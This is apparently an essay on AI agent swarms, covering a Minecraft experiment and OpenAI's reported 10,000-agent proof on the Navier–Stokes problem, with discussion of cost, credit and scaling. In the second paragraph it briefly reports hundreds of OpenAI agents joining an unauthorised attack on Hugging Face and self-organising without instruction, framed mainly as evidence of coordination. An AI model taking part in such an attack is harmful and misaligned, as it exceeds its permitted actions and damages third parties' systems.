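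A swarm of agents can waste its time, as in one anecdote from autumn 2026. Researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs put 50 agents into the video game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and that the agents abandoned many of their early plans. They survived after that but became absorbed in procedure. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

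The account gives no results for a smaller group, so it is unclear whether five agents would have built more. OpenAI's agents have organised themselves far better elsewhere. In July 2026 hundreds of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Understanding AI reports that they formed teams and divided the work without being told to. The difference may be partly due to the goal, because an agent can more easily check whether it has broken into a computer than whether a civilisation is thriving.

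### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The largest swarm with a public result worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a flow can break down even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. This would prove one of the statements that would officially settle the problem.

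OpenAI began on 1 September by assigning groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and write to others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

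One group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each, and passed these on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model when one became available. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

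The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message per 48,000 tokens. Most of the agents' output therefore went into their own work rather than messages. These figures don't give the total compute because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the model or how much text the agents read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

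GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, whose checker accepted it. A proof that Lean accepts is unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. OpenAI published both versions of the proof so that outside mathematicians could check this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved, but neither OpenAI's own check nor the magazine's report is independent verification. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

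Credit is also disputed. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

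### The missing run with fewer agents

Even if the proof is entirely correct, one success can't show how much the number of agents contributed. Suppose 10,000 agents would solve the problem in 90% of attempts. If 1,000 agents would solve it just as often, the other 9,000 added nothing to the chance of success, but if 1,000 would solve it in only 1% of attempts, the other 9,000 accounted for nearly all of it. A single success with 10,000 agents is equally likely in both cases.

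The history of the run makes the number of agents even harder to interpret. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made it look like the most promising problem, so the large number was partly a result of earlier progress. The Euler hint, the exchange of ideas between groups and the better version of the model all came within the same few days, and any of them could have mattered more than the extra agents. Brown gives multi-agent work little of the credit.

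The Euler run is the closest comparison at a smaller scale. It used about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, and it also settled an open question. But OpenAI had classed that question among the easier ones, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of using more agent-hours.

Ord's estimate gives a rough idea of how much time the extra agents might have saved. If λ was between 0.5 and 0.7 and the solution only required enough work, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days to do what 10,000 did in under four, but would have used only a third to a half as many agent-hours. This assumes that a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to a much stronger model, and that the smaller group would not have got stuck.

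A direct test would run 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on the same version of the model, with the same prompts and the same total number of tokens, and repeat each run several times. Each run would cost millions of dollars, which is expensive even for OpenAI. The Euler problem would be cheaper to test first. Ten agents could match the original 5,000 agent-hours in about three weeks, but the test would be valid only if the model had not already seen the published proof.
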